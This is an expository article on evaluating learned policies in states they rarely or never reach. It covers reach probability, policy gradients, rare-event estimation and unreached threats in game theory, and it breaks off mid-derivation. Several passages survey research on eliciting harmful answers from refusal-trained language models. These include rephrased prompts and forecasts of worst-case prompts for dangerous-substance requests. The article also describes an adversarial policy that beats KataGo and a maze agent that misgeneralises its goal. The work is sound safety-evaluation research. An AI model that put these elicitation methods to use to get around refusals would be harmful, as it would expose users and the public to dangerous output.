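# Evaluating learned policies on scenarios their own behaviour makes unlikely or unreachable

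## The situations a policy meets and the situations it is tested on

A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, in each situation. The policies discussed here are trained neural networks that take in a board position, a camera image or the text of a conversation, and output a move, a turn of the steering wheel or the next words. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and training shifts it towards those that earned more reward. Evaluators often test a policy by constructing a scenario, letting the policy act in it and recording the result.

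A policy's earlier actions affect which situations it meets later. For example, a driving system that keeps a long gap to the car in front will rarely have to brake at the last moment, and a language model that refuses to plan a fraud will rarely be halfway through one. An evaluator can still construct either scenario, but the meaning of the result depends on how often, if ever, the policy would reach that scenario on its own.

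### A fork in the path

Suppose a robot walks along a path that forks. Its policy takes the left branch with probability 0.999 and the right branch with probability 0.001. On the right branch it errs 40% of the time, say by walking into a ditch. A rollout is one run from the starting point in which the robot chooses every action. The policy's own distribution consists of the situations it meets over many rollouts, together with their frequencies. The right branch is a very small part of that distribution.

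Two numbers describe the right-hand path. Its reach probability, which is how often the robot gets there by itself per rollout, is 0.001. Its conditional failure rate, which is how often the robot errs once it is there, is 0.4. Multiplying them gives the failures that this path contributes per rollout:

0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004

In 10,000 rollouts about ten robots turn right and about four end up in the ditch. If the evaluator instead carries the robot past the fork and sets it down on the right-hand path 10,000 times, about 4,000 do. Both counts are correct. Someone who took the 40% for a failure rate in ordinary use would overstate that path's contribution a thousandfold, and someone who took the 0.0004 for a measure of how well the robot handles the right-hand path would be wrong by the same factor in the other direction. (Failures on the left-hand path come on top. The overall failure rate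 is the sum of such products over all the separate ways a rollout can go.)

One reason to place the robot directly on the right-hand path is that it would take about 100,000 rollouts for the robot to get there unaided a hundred times. This shortcut assumes that a robot placed on the path behaves like one that walked there. The assumption is safe if the policy's input covers only the robot's present surroundings, and less safe if it also includes a record of the robot's past.

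### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) formally defines the division between situations a policy meets and those it does not. The definition starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting step by step, which has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving to s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function. The agent starts in a state s₀ from a permitted set S₀ and follows its policy π. Let Π be the set of all policies and α a small positive number.

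- The on-policy states are those that the agent encounters with probability greater than α when it follows π from s₀.
- The reachable states are those that an agent encounters with probability greater than α by following any policy π′ in Π. One suitable policy is enough.
- The off-policy states are the reachable states that are not on-policy.
- The unreachable states are the members of S that are not reachable.

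Whether a situation counts as off-policy depends on the threshold α. For the same robot, the right-hand path is off-policy when α is 0.01 and on-policy when α is 0.0001. The label is convenient, but an estimate of the reach probability, where one exists, is more informative.

Witty and colleagues illustrate the division with a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves towards a goal worth a reward of +1. The agent always starts on the same square and has three actions: right, right and up, and right and down. Every action moves it one column to the right, so the upper left corner, the lower left corner and a pocket behind a wall in the lower left are unreachable under any policy. An agent placed in the upper left corner could still reach the goal, however. That corner is unreachable only because the agent is not allowed to start there, and adding it to S₀ would make it reachable.

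An unreachable state must still be a valid state. S contains only states for which the transition function is defined, so a screen of random pixels is not a state of a video game, and a policy's response to it doesn't show how well the policy plays. These distinctions are less sharp for text. A language model normally gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so almost no text is strictly unreachable. Off-policy text therefore means text that the model would not plausibly have written at that point.

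Policy-dependent scenarios fall outside the division. Their premise depends on what the tested system would choose, as when a predictor has already acted on its forecast of that choice. The system's decision in the test may then determine whether the scenario can arise at all.

Machine learning models are usually tested on data held back from training. Witty and colleagues object to doing this in reinforcement learning because the policy generates its own training data. Held-back data would come from the same narrow region as the rest, so an agent could pass by performing well on only a tiny subset of states. Outside evaluators may also have the training environment but no record of the training episodes, so they cannot tell whether the agent visited a given off-policy state while exploring. They can be sure that it never visited an unreachable state, provided training used the same starting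 points.

In the gridworld, an agent that stores its value estimates in a table, with one entry per state and action, could visit every reachable square during training and learn the right entries for each. It would then do well both on-policy and off-policy, but few people would say it had generalised. Its entries for the upper left corner, which it cannot reach, would still be untrained.

### What training settles, and what it leaves open

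A neural network does give an answer in the upper left corner, because the same arithmetic runs on any input of the right shape. The last step usually turns the results into probabilities that sum to one, and no output means "unfamiliar" unless the designers build one in. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning with earlier data, calls a network's predictions outside its training data "undefined". The network still predicts something there, but the data do not determine what it predicts. In states the demonstrations never covered, a policy trained to imitate them may give some actions much higher probability than others. The paper's remedy is a network designed to return to an even spread of probability over the actions in such states.

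Value predictions, which estimate how good a state is, have the same problem. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) studies states that combine objects in ways not seen in training, and describes value predictions for those states as highly unreliable. More exploration would not help, because these states are unreachable in the training environment.

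For states that are reachable but rare, the looseness can be read off the formula that drives much of reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's parameters θ in the direction that most increases V, the expected total reward from the start. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give this direction in a form equivalent to

$$\nabla_\theta V=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

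Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the agent takes a in s and follows its policy afterwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The weight d(s) measures how often the policy visits s:

$$d(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s)$$

The sum has one term for each state, weighted by d(s). A state the policy never visits has weight zero, however badly the policy would act there. In practice nobody needs to calculate d(s). As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the states the agent visits when it runs are the sample.

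The effect is easiest to see if each state has parameters of its own, one per action, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. The gradient for the parameter of action a in state s is then

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

where the advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose that the first state on each branch of the fork offers the same actions, with the same probabilities and advantages. The correction on the right-hand path is then 999 times smaller than the one on the left. Agarwal and colleagues remark that d(s) "effectively scales down the learning rate" for the state's parameters.

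Training can also make a rare state rarer. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes an environment with two states, i and j, in which the policy at first spends 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. Learning at i makes the agent more likely to stay there, so it visits j less often and learns more slowly at j. The share of time spent in j falls to as little as one part in ten million during a long plateau in the average reward. Similarly, the sooner the robot at the fork learned to go left, the less it may have learned about going right.

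A training run that has stopped improving is therefore weak evidence that the policy acts well in rare states. A gradient close to zero can mean that the policy is nearly optimal, or that it does not visit the states where it could do better. Kakade and Langford describe the usual objective as "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". They proposed restarting the agent from a more even spread of states during training, which in the robot example means placing the robot past the fork while it is still learning. Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent approaches the best policy in every state if each state has its own parameters, the gradients are exact, the steps are small enough, and the starting distribution gives every state positive probability. They leave open whether it does so without the last condition.

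The weights d(s) apply only to methods that learn from the policy's current behaviour. When a system learns from recorded games, human demonstrations or a large body of text, the frequencies in that data replace them, and a language model may well have been trained on a great deal of text about situations that it would never bring about. Also, because a neural network shares parameters across states, an update made on the left-hand path changes the answers on the right-hand path too. This generalisation can make those answers better or worse.

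Generalisation may well be enough if the two paths require the same skill in keeping away from ditches. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that training on more of the reachable states helps even in unreachable ones. A policy trained only on the states along its best route may rely on an accidental feature of those states, such as a background colour that happens to coincide with a certain move. Training on states where the same move succeeds against other backgrounds makes the network more likely to ignore the colour, even when the colour is new to it.

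However, a network cannot learn by generalising which of two rules its designers meant when both fit nearly all of its experience. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a mouse that learns to look for cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward except in the few mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The researchers prove that if the share of such mazes in training is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, some policy within that margin still goes to the corner.

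The same reasoning applies to the fork. Suppose a rollout earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A robot that walks into the ditch every time it turns right has an expected reward only 0.001 lower than one that never walks into the ditch. If training stops anywhere within 0.001 of the best possible score, it may have produced either robot, and we can't tell which from the score.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. The accompanying experiments give some indication. With standard training on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse kept pursuing the wrong goal until the mazes that exposed the error made up about 10% of the training set in two environments and about 1% in a third. The experimenters made those mazes rare, whereas the right-hand path is rare because of the robot's own choices, but rarity reduces the reward at stake in the same way. Excellent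 training results are therefore compatible with an error rate of either 40% or zero on a path the policy hardly ever takes, so the rate has to be measured on that path directly.

### What such a test is for

The number an evaluator needs depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Forecasting behaviour in use requires the product of the reach probability and the conditional failure rate, which is 0.0004 in the example. The evaluator also has to estimate the reach probability under conditions like those of use, because a robot that turns right once in a thousand runs in the laboratory may turn right far more often in a town where roadworks block the left branch.

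The evaluator may instead want to know how the system would act if something else, such as another driver, a user, an opponent or a fault, put it in the scenario. The relevant measure is then the conditional failure rate, and the probability that the system would reach the scenario by itself doesn't matter. For example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, which had learned the board game Go by playing against itself and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. It won mainly by luring KataGo into letting a large ring of KataGo's stones be captured. Self-play had presumably not produced such positions often enough for training to correct the mistake.

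To win this way, the opponent must bring about the position and KataGo must then misplay it. If all the wins came this way, each step happened in more than 97% of games. The probability of reaching such a position, estimated from KataGo's games against itself, would have been useless for predicting this.

Anyone testing for this purpose should be able to say what, other than the policy's own behaviour, could produce the situation. Wang and colleagues criticise a concurrent attack on KataGo by other researchers, which added two stones to the board, because the move history then implied that KataGo itself had just chosen a poor move. They add that an attacker who could force moves on KataGo might as well force it to resign. Their own attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

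The conditional failure rate is also enough for tests that look for gaps in competence, as long as there is a baseline to compare it with. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested 15 language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took problems that a model could solve, cut its reasoning off partway, inserted the opening of its reasoning about an unrelated problem, and let it continue. On mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average on the ordinary mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered in only 33.4% of cases. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on the benchmarks and recovered in 98.4% of cases.

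A model's performance along its own path was thus a poor guide to its performance off that path. The recovery rates also do not predict how often these models fail when they work alone, since a model seldom switches to another problem partway through one. The rates are relevant to a use that Li and Goyal have in mind, in which several models write parts of the same chain of reasoning.

The remaining purpose is to find out what causes a choice. This requires comparing at least two conditional rates, from scenarios that differ in only one respect, and the result is the difference between them. Suppose the right-hand path is both narrower and darker than the left. The evaluator cannot tell from the 40% rate alone which difference is responsible. But if the rate falls to 5% when the evaluator lights the path without changing its width, darkness accounted for most of the original rate.

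States taken from another player's game are rarely suitable for this because they differ from the agent's usual states in many ways at once, as Witty and colleagues point out. They recommend changing a single element of the underlying situation, such as the position of one object, and built a version of the Atari game Amidar that lets the experimenter do so. Often no policy could reach the altered state, but this does not matter for a question about causes, because the comparison does not use the probability of reaching either state.

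## Estimating how often the system reaches the scenario by itself

In the fork example, the robot's reach probability was given as 0.001, but an evaluator usually has to estimate it. The simplest way is plain sampling, which means running the system many times from its usual starting points and counting the rollouts that enter the scenario.

### Counting visits

If the reach probability is p, the system needs 1/p rollouts on average for each visit. The estimate of p after N rollouts is the number of visits divided by N, and its relative error is typically about

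$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

For small p, the relative error is close to 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of visits. Ten visits therefore give a relative error of about 32%, and a hundred give about 10%. Reaching a relative error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) rollouts, as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. A relative error of 10% takes 100,000 rollouts for the robot, and 100 million for a scenario a thousand times rarer.

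Often none of the rollouts reaches the scenario. If each rollout reaches it with probability p, the probability that all N miss it is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np), which drops to 5% when Np is about 3. If p were larger than 3/N, the chance of seeing no visits would be below 5%, so the evaluator can report 3/N as an upper 95% bound on p. After 10,000 rollouts without a visit, the bound is 0.0003. If p were 0.0002, 10,000 rollouts would still all miss the scenario about one time in seven, and a million rollouts in ordinary use would reach it about 200 times.

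The bound applies only to the conditions of the rollouts. Chance enters a driving system's rollouts through the traffic, and a language model's through the users' prompts and the random choice of each token (a word or part of a word). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts to 74% of the requests.

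The wording of the prompt also mattered. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it a trick. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rephrasing. A reach probability measured on a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often the scenario occurs across many users, so the evaluator has to sample prompts as well as answers.

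### The probability of a text and the probability of a scenario

A language model assigns a probability to every token, so the evaluator can multiply these to get the exact probability of a given text without running any rollouts. If the scenario begins with 40 tokens written by the model, and their log-probabilities average −0.5, the probability of that text is e^(−20), or about two in a billion.

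Any particular text of some length has a low total probability, just as any particular sequence of 29 coin tosses has a probability of about two in a billion, so a low total doesn't make a text unusual. An average log-probability of −0.5 per token corresponds to a probability of about 0.61, which means a typical token in the text was quite likely under the model. To find out whether the text is ordinary output, the evaluator has to compare it with the model's own samples. The evaluator can have the model write 1,000 continuations of the same length from the same point and compute the average log-probability of each. If most of them fall between −0.4 and −0.7, a text at −0.5 is ordinary and a text at −3 is far outside the model's usual range. A text at −0.05 would also be unusual, perhaps because it repeats itself.

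Even an ordinary text is only one way the scenario can come about. If the scenario is that the model promises a customer a refund it cannot give, the reach probability is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that contain such a promise, and the probability of any one of them is only a lower bound. There are too many possible texts to compute this sum directly. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can produce about 10^47 different ten-token sequences. The evaluator therefore has to sample outputs and use a rule or a second model to decide which of them belong to the scenario.

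Errors by the judge matter more as the scenario gets rarer. Suppose the true probability is 0.0001 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. The measured rate will be about 0.0011, eleven times the true rate, and taking more samples won't correct it. Reading the flagged outputs by hand reduces this error, and there are usually few to read when the scenario is rare.

### Importance sampling

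Suppose the scenario lies behind four forks, and the robot takes the branch towards it with probability 0.1 at each fork. The reach probability is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. An evaluator who runs 10,000 plain rollouts can expect one visit, and the resulting estimate has a relative error of about 100%.

Importance sampling gets more out of the same number of rollouts. The evaluator draws them from a proposal, a changed set of probabilities that makes the scenario more common, and then corrects for the change. Let P(y) be the probability of the path y when the system runs normally, Q(y) its probability under the proposal, and Φ(y) a marker that equals 1 if the path enters the scenario and 0 if it does not. Then

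$$p=\sum_y P(y)\,\Phi(y)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,\Phi(y)$$

The second sum is an average over rollouts drawn from the proposal, with each visit weighted by P(y)/Q(y) instead of 1. The evaluator estimates it by adding the weights of the observed visits and dividing by N.

In the example, the evaluator could make the robot take the relevant branch with a probability of 0.56 at each fork. The robot then reaches the scenario about 10% of the time, because 0.56⁴ is about 0.1. Each visit has a weight of (0.1/0.56)⁴, or about 0.001. In 10,000 rollouts there are about 1,000 visits, whose weights add up to about 1, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct probability of 0.0001. Since all visits have the same weight, only their number varies between repetitions, and the relative error is √(0.9/1,000), or about 3%. Plain sampling would need about 11 million rollouts to achieve the same error.

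Equal weights are the best case. Yang and colleagues split the relative variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here r is the probability of the scenario under the proposal, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of the paths into the scenario. If the proposal multiplies them all by the same factor, χ² is zero. If χ² is 9, the error in the example rises from 3% to 10%.

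An uneven proposal can also mislead the evaluator without any visible sign. Suppose there are two routes into the scenario, each with a probability of 0.00005, and the proposal takes the first route in 10% of rollouts and the second in one in a million. The evaluator runs 10,000 rollouts and sees about 1,000 visits, all by the first route and all with a weight of 0.0005. The estimate is 0.00005 with an apparent error of 3%, but the true value is 0.0001. If the evaluator repeats the whole experiment many times, the second route appears in about one of every hundred repetitions, with a weight of 50, and the estimate jumps to about 0.005. The estimates are therefore correct on average, even though almost every one of them is wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that evaluators cannot tell from the observed weights whether the proposal has neglected paths that never appeared. Published tests of these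 methods are therefore most informative when the researchers also knew the true probability.

### Rare failures on a simulated highway

O'Kelly and colleagues tested a driving system on a simulated stretch of the I-80 highway in California with five other vehicles. They left the system unchanged and altered the traffic around it, including the other cars' starting positions and speeds and the neural networks that steered them. They had trained these networks on recordings of human drivers. The weights depend only on the traffic model, so the method works even when the evaluator cannot inspect the system's internals. The researchers estimated how often the time to a collision fell below a threshold during a rollout, which is the combined probability that the system would get into a dangerous situation and fail to get out of it.

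The proposal distribution came from the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous (the worst 1% in the main experiments), shifts the distribution of traffic towards them, and repeats.

For a system that relied mainly on lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, 1.3 million plain rollouts gave a reference value of 12.4 in a million for the rarest event, with a standard error of 3.1. The weighted estimate from 100,000 rollouts was 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of plain rollouts gave 20 in a million, with a standard error of 14.1. The weighted estimate was compatible with the reference but only slightly more precise than plain sampling. For an event about a hundred times more common, the weighted estimate was 1,080 in a million and the reference was 1,330, a gap of about 2.5 times their combined standard error. One possible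 explanation is that a proposal tuned to the rarest event undersampled some of the more common ones.

The comparison also leaves out the half a million simulations (100 rounds of 5,000) used to find the proposal. For a camera-based system, the search needed only 20 rounds of 1,000, but the researchers could check their weighted estimates only against 50,000 plain rollouts, so the reference value was itself very uncertain.

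### Weights over long paths

The weight of a path is the product of the ratios of the system's probability to the proposal's at each step where they differ. If the system is 1.2 times as likely as the proposal to take each of 50 steps, the weight is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. If it is 0.8 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00001. A few rollouts can then determine most of the estimate, even over 50 tokens, which is a short answer for a language model.

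Angell and colleagues deal with this by using the proposal to generate only the opening of an answer. The tested model generates the rest, so all later ratios are exactly 1. With ten altered steps instead of 50, a ratio of 1.2 at each step gives a weight of only about 6. They also blend some of the tested model's probabilities into the proposal at each step. If the tested model's share is a tenth, no single ratio can exceed 10.

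Their proposal is the tested model with its internal activations shifted along a direction computed from the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless examples. They drew 1,000 weighted samples per request and compared the results with those from 10,000 plain samples. The two generally agreed, and the researchers estimated a 10- to 20-fold saving. However, the comparison left out every request for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer. One of their published estimates is a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for a request to Phi-4, which 10,000 plain samples cannot confirm, since they can only show that the probability is below 0.0003.

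Yang and colleagues took more care to test against known probabilities, choosing more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they could obtain reference values independently. Their method retrains a copy of the tested model to make the event more likely, while penalising the copy for departing too far from the original. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. After training, estimates for GPT-2 Small used only 128 samples each, and for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but too coarse for finer distinctions. Checking hundreds of events required so much sampling that they tested no model larger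 than about 2.6 billion parameters.

They also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which makes small changes to texts and uses a score to guide them towards rare ones. It found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but they plausibly explain the result by noting that small changes rarely lead from one kind of text to a very different one.

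### Multilevel splitting

Weights can be avoided altogether if the scenario has recognisable stages on the way to it. The evaluator in the example starts 2,500 rollouts and stops them after the first fork. About 250 have taken the branch that leads towards the scenario. The evaluator discards the others, makes ten copies of each survivor, and runs these 2,500 copies to the second fork, where about 250 again go the right way. After four such stages, the estimate is the product of the four observed fractions:

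0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Each fraction has a relative variance of 0.9/250 = 0.0036. The four variances add up to about 0.0144, so the relative error is about 12%. The evaluator has run 10,000 partial rollouts. Running 10,000 complete rollouts instead would have given a relative error of about 100%.

Because the system chooses every action itself, according to its usual probabilities, the survivors of the last stage are real examples of how it gets into the scenario, including the history that led there. The evaluator can then continue these rollouts to see how often they fail. The method requires a simulator that can save and copy a state, some randomness after the copying (otherwise all ten copies do the same thing), and a measure of progress that distinguishes the promising rollouts from the others. The figure of 12% also assumes that all survivors of a stage have an equal chance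 of getting through the next. If success at the third fork depends on something that happened before the first, and it happened in only two of the 250 survivors, copying those two repeats the same chance event without sampling it again.

Although unfinished text is easy to copy, it is hard to measure how close it is to the scenario of interest. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have a model write many answers in parallel and pause it at regular intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. Each group then receives about the same number of continuations, which divide the group's share of the probability among them, however small that share is. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the groups are formed, although a poor grouping makes it less precise.

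In practice, grouping unfinished samples can make the estimate much less precise. One test estimates how often a small story-writing model continues a harmless opening with a toxic story. Grouping unfinished stories by how toxic they already were was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, presumably because the ending is hard to predict from the first few words. Grouping them at random was 0.18 times as efficient. The best variant grouped the stories by the model's internal activations at first and by the toxicity score later on, and it was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. The reference value, 1.24 in 100,000, came from 13 toxic stories among 1,048,576 plain samples, so it has a relative error of about 28%. The best variant's estimates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000 around a mean of 1.29 in 100,000.

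Splitting showed a clearer advantage when Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold that defined the event and reused their existing samples. The change raised the reference probability from 0.00004 to 0.00029. The splitting estimates lay between 0.000285 and 0.00033. Two methods whose proposals targeted the original event gave 0.00011 and 0.00012, because they had rarely produced the milder stories that the new definition added.

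*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses another variant of splitting, applied to a model's internal activations, which can change gradually, unlike text. The method estimates how much probability the rare region contains, which the paper distinguishes from the easier task of finding one failure.

### Logs from another policy

Sometimes the evaluator can't run the new system at all and has only records of an older one. The same weighting applies. If the old policy β produced the logs and the new policy π is under test, the weight of a logged path is

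$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The transition probabilities T cancel, so the evaluator does not need a model of the environment and only has to know how likely each policy was to take each logged action. Estimating a policy's behaviour this way is called off-policy evaluation.

Suppose the old robot turned right at the single fork with probability 0.001, and a new one turns right half the time. The old robot's 10,000 logged rollouts contain about ten right turns, each with a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500. These weights add up to about 5,000, and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimated reach probability of 0.5, with a relative error of about 32%.

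Now suppose that the old robot always turned left. The logs contain no right turns to weight, so the estimate is exactly zero, and it looks precise because all 10,000 rollouts agree. This is a failure of support. The old robot must have a positive probability of taking every path into the scenario that the new policy might take. An importance sampling proposal must meet the same condition, which is one reason Angell and colleagues blend the tested model's own probabilities into theirs.

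The average weight of all logged rollouts is a partial check on whether the logs cover everything the new policy does. If they do, the average is about 1. In the example, every left turn has a weight of 0.5, so the average is 0.5, which shows that half of the new robot's behaviour is missing from the logs. The check is weakest for rare scenarios, which are the ones that matter here. If the new robot turned right only once in a thousand rollouts, the average would be 0.999, and nobody would notice that right turns were missing.

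A policy that always takes its preferred action, as many driving systems do, leaves logs with very little support for any other policy. Language models that choose tokens at random give almost every text some support, but the importance weights become extremely large over a few hundred tokens. An evaluator who can run the new model avoids both problems by having it continue real conversations.

### Extrapolating from what is observable

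Importance sampling and splitting both require the evaluator to produce at least some visits to the scenario. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, so both methods fail. The hash's probability is still easy to estimate, because hashes behave like random numbers and each has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

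This motivated a method that estimates the probability of a rare output without searching for an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton record a model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, and combine every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. 65,536 inputs yield about four billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share that would lead to the rare output.

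Wu and Hilton compared recombining activations with two forms of importance sampling on small language models of one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, and the event was that a particular token came out as the most probable next one. They used 2³² random inputs, or about 4.3 billion, to obtain the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best on average, followed by recombining activations. Both did better than guessing the same value for every token, which is the best that plain sampling could do on this budget.

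The known answers are rough for the rarest tokens, because even 4.3 billion inputs yield only about four hits. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. An evaluator faced with a new rare event has no such probabilities to fit a curve to.

A different kind of extrapolation goes from a small number of prompts to a large one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with the elicitation probability of each prompt, the probability that it draws out the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk in use comes from the few worst prompts, and a small test set probably does not contain them. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

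$$-\log Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

with two constants c and k, which they fit to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some grounds for this form.

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the negative logarithm of Q by the same factor. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The negative base-10 logarithm falls from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its previous value. The forecast is then 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, a probability of about 0.002, and 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, a probability of about 0.017. A behaviour that looks negligible in a test with 1,000 prompts may therefore be fairly easy to elicit with the worst prompt among 100,000.

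To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, all asking how to make it. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts in the test set, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

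In most of these tests the behaviour was one fixed sentence, because the model can calculate its probability in a single pass. A paraphrase did not count, so the known answers were exact probabilities of that sentence, not of the scenario. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. None of the tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. All of them drew the small and the large set of prompts from the same source, whereas real users, especially hostile ones, may change how they ask.

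### When to sample and when to construct

Whether plain sampling is practical depends on how long a rollout takes and on p. At one second each, 10,000 rollouts take less than three hours and 100 million take more than three years. A small pilot run is usually enough to tell whether plain sampling is practical.

If the pilot suggests that sampling can feasibly produce about a hundred visits to the scenario, the evaluator should sample. A hundred visits are enough to estimate the reach probability to within about 10% of its value. They also show how the system behaves in the scenario, so the evaluator doesn't need to construct it. If the system fails in 40 of the visits, the estimated conditional failure rate is 40%, give or take five percentage points.

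If the pilot produces few or no visits, the evaluator should construct the scenario to measure the conditional failure rate, and use the pilot's bound on the probability of reaching it. With no visits in 10,000 rollouts and a conditional failure rate of 40%, the scenario contributes at most about 0.0003 × 0.4 = 0.00012 failures per rollout, provided the system behaves in the constructed scenario as it would if it had got there by itself. That is low enough for some uses. For others, importance sampling or splitting can narrow the range further, but the evaluator should first check the chosen method against plain sampling on a milder version of the scenario, one common enough for plain sampling to give the right answer.

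## Asking for the choice or placing the system in the situation

Asking people or language models what they would do in a scenario takes less work than constructing it. The two methods can give different answers, and a small example from game theory shows why.

### A threat that nobody tests

One firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war.

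| Outcome | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 2 |
| Enter, accommodate | 1 | 1 |
| Enter, fight | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the incumbent plans to fight any entry and the entrant knows this. The entrant would lose 1 by entering, so it stays out and the incumbent collects 2. Neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. The incumbent never has to carry out its plan, so an evaluator could watch this market for years without learning how the incumbent responds to entry. If the entrant came in anyway, an incumbent that chose afresh would accommodate and earn 1 rather than fight and lose 1.

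The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of judging such unreached choices. The first, subgame perfection (1965), requires the players' plans to form an equilibrium from every point where the rest of the game is itself a complete game, even if play never reaches that point. After entry, only the incumbent's decision remains, and fighting is worse for the incumbent than accommodating. The only plans that meet the requirement are for the entrant to enter and the incumbent to accommodate.

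Trembling-hand perfection (1975) assumes instead that players occasionally slip. Say the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. The incumbent's expected payoffs are then

$$\text{fight: } 2(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon=2-3\varepsilon\qquad\text{accommodate: } 2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon=2-\varepsilon$$

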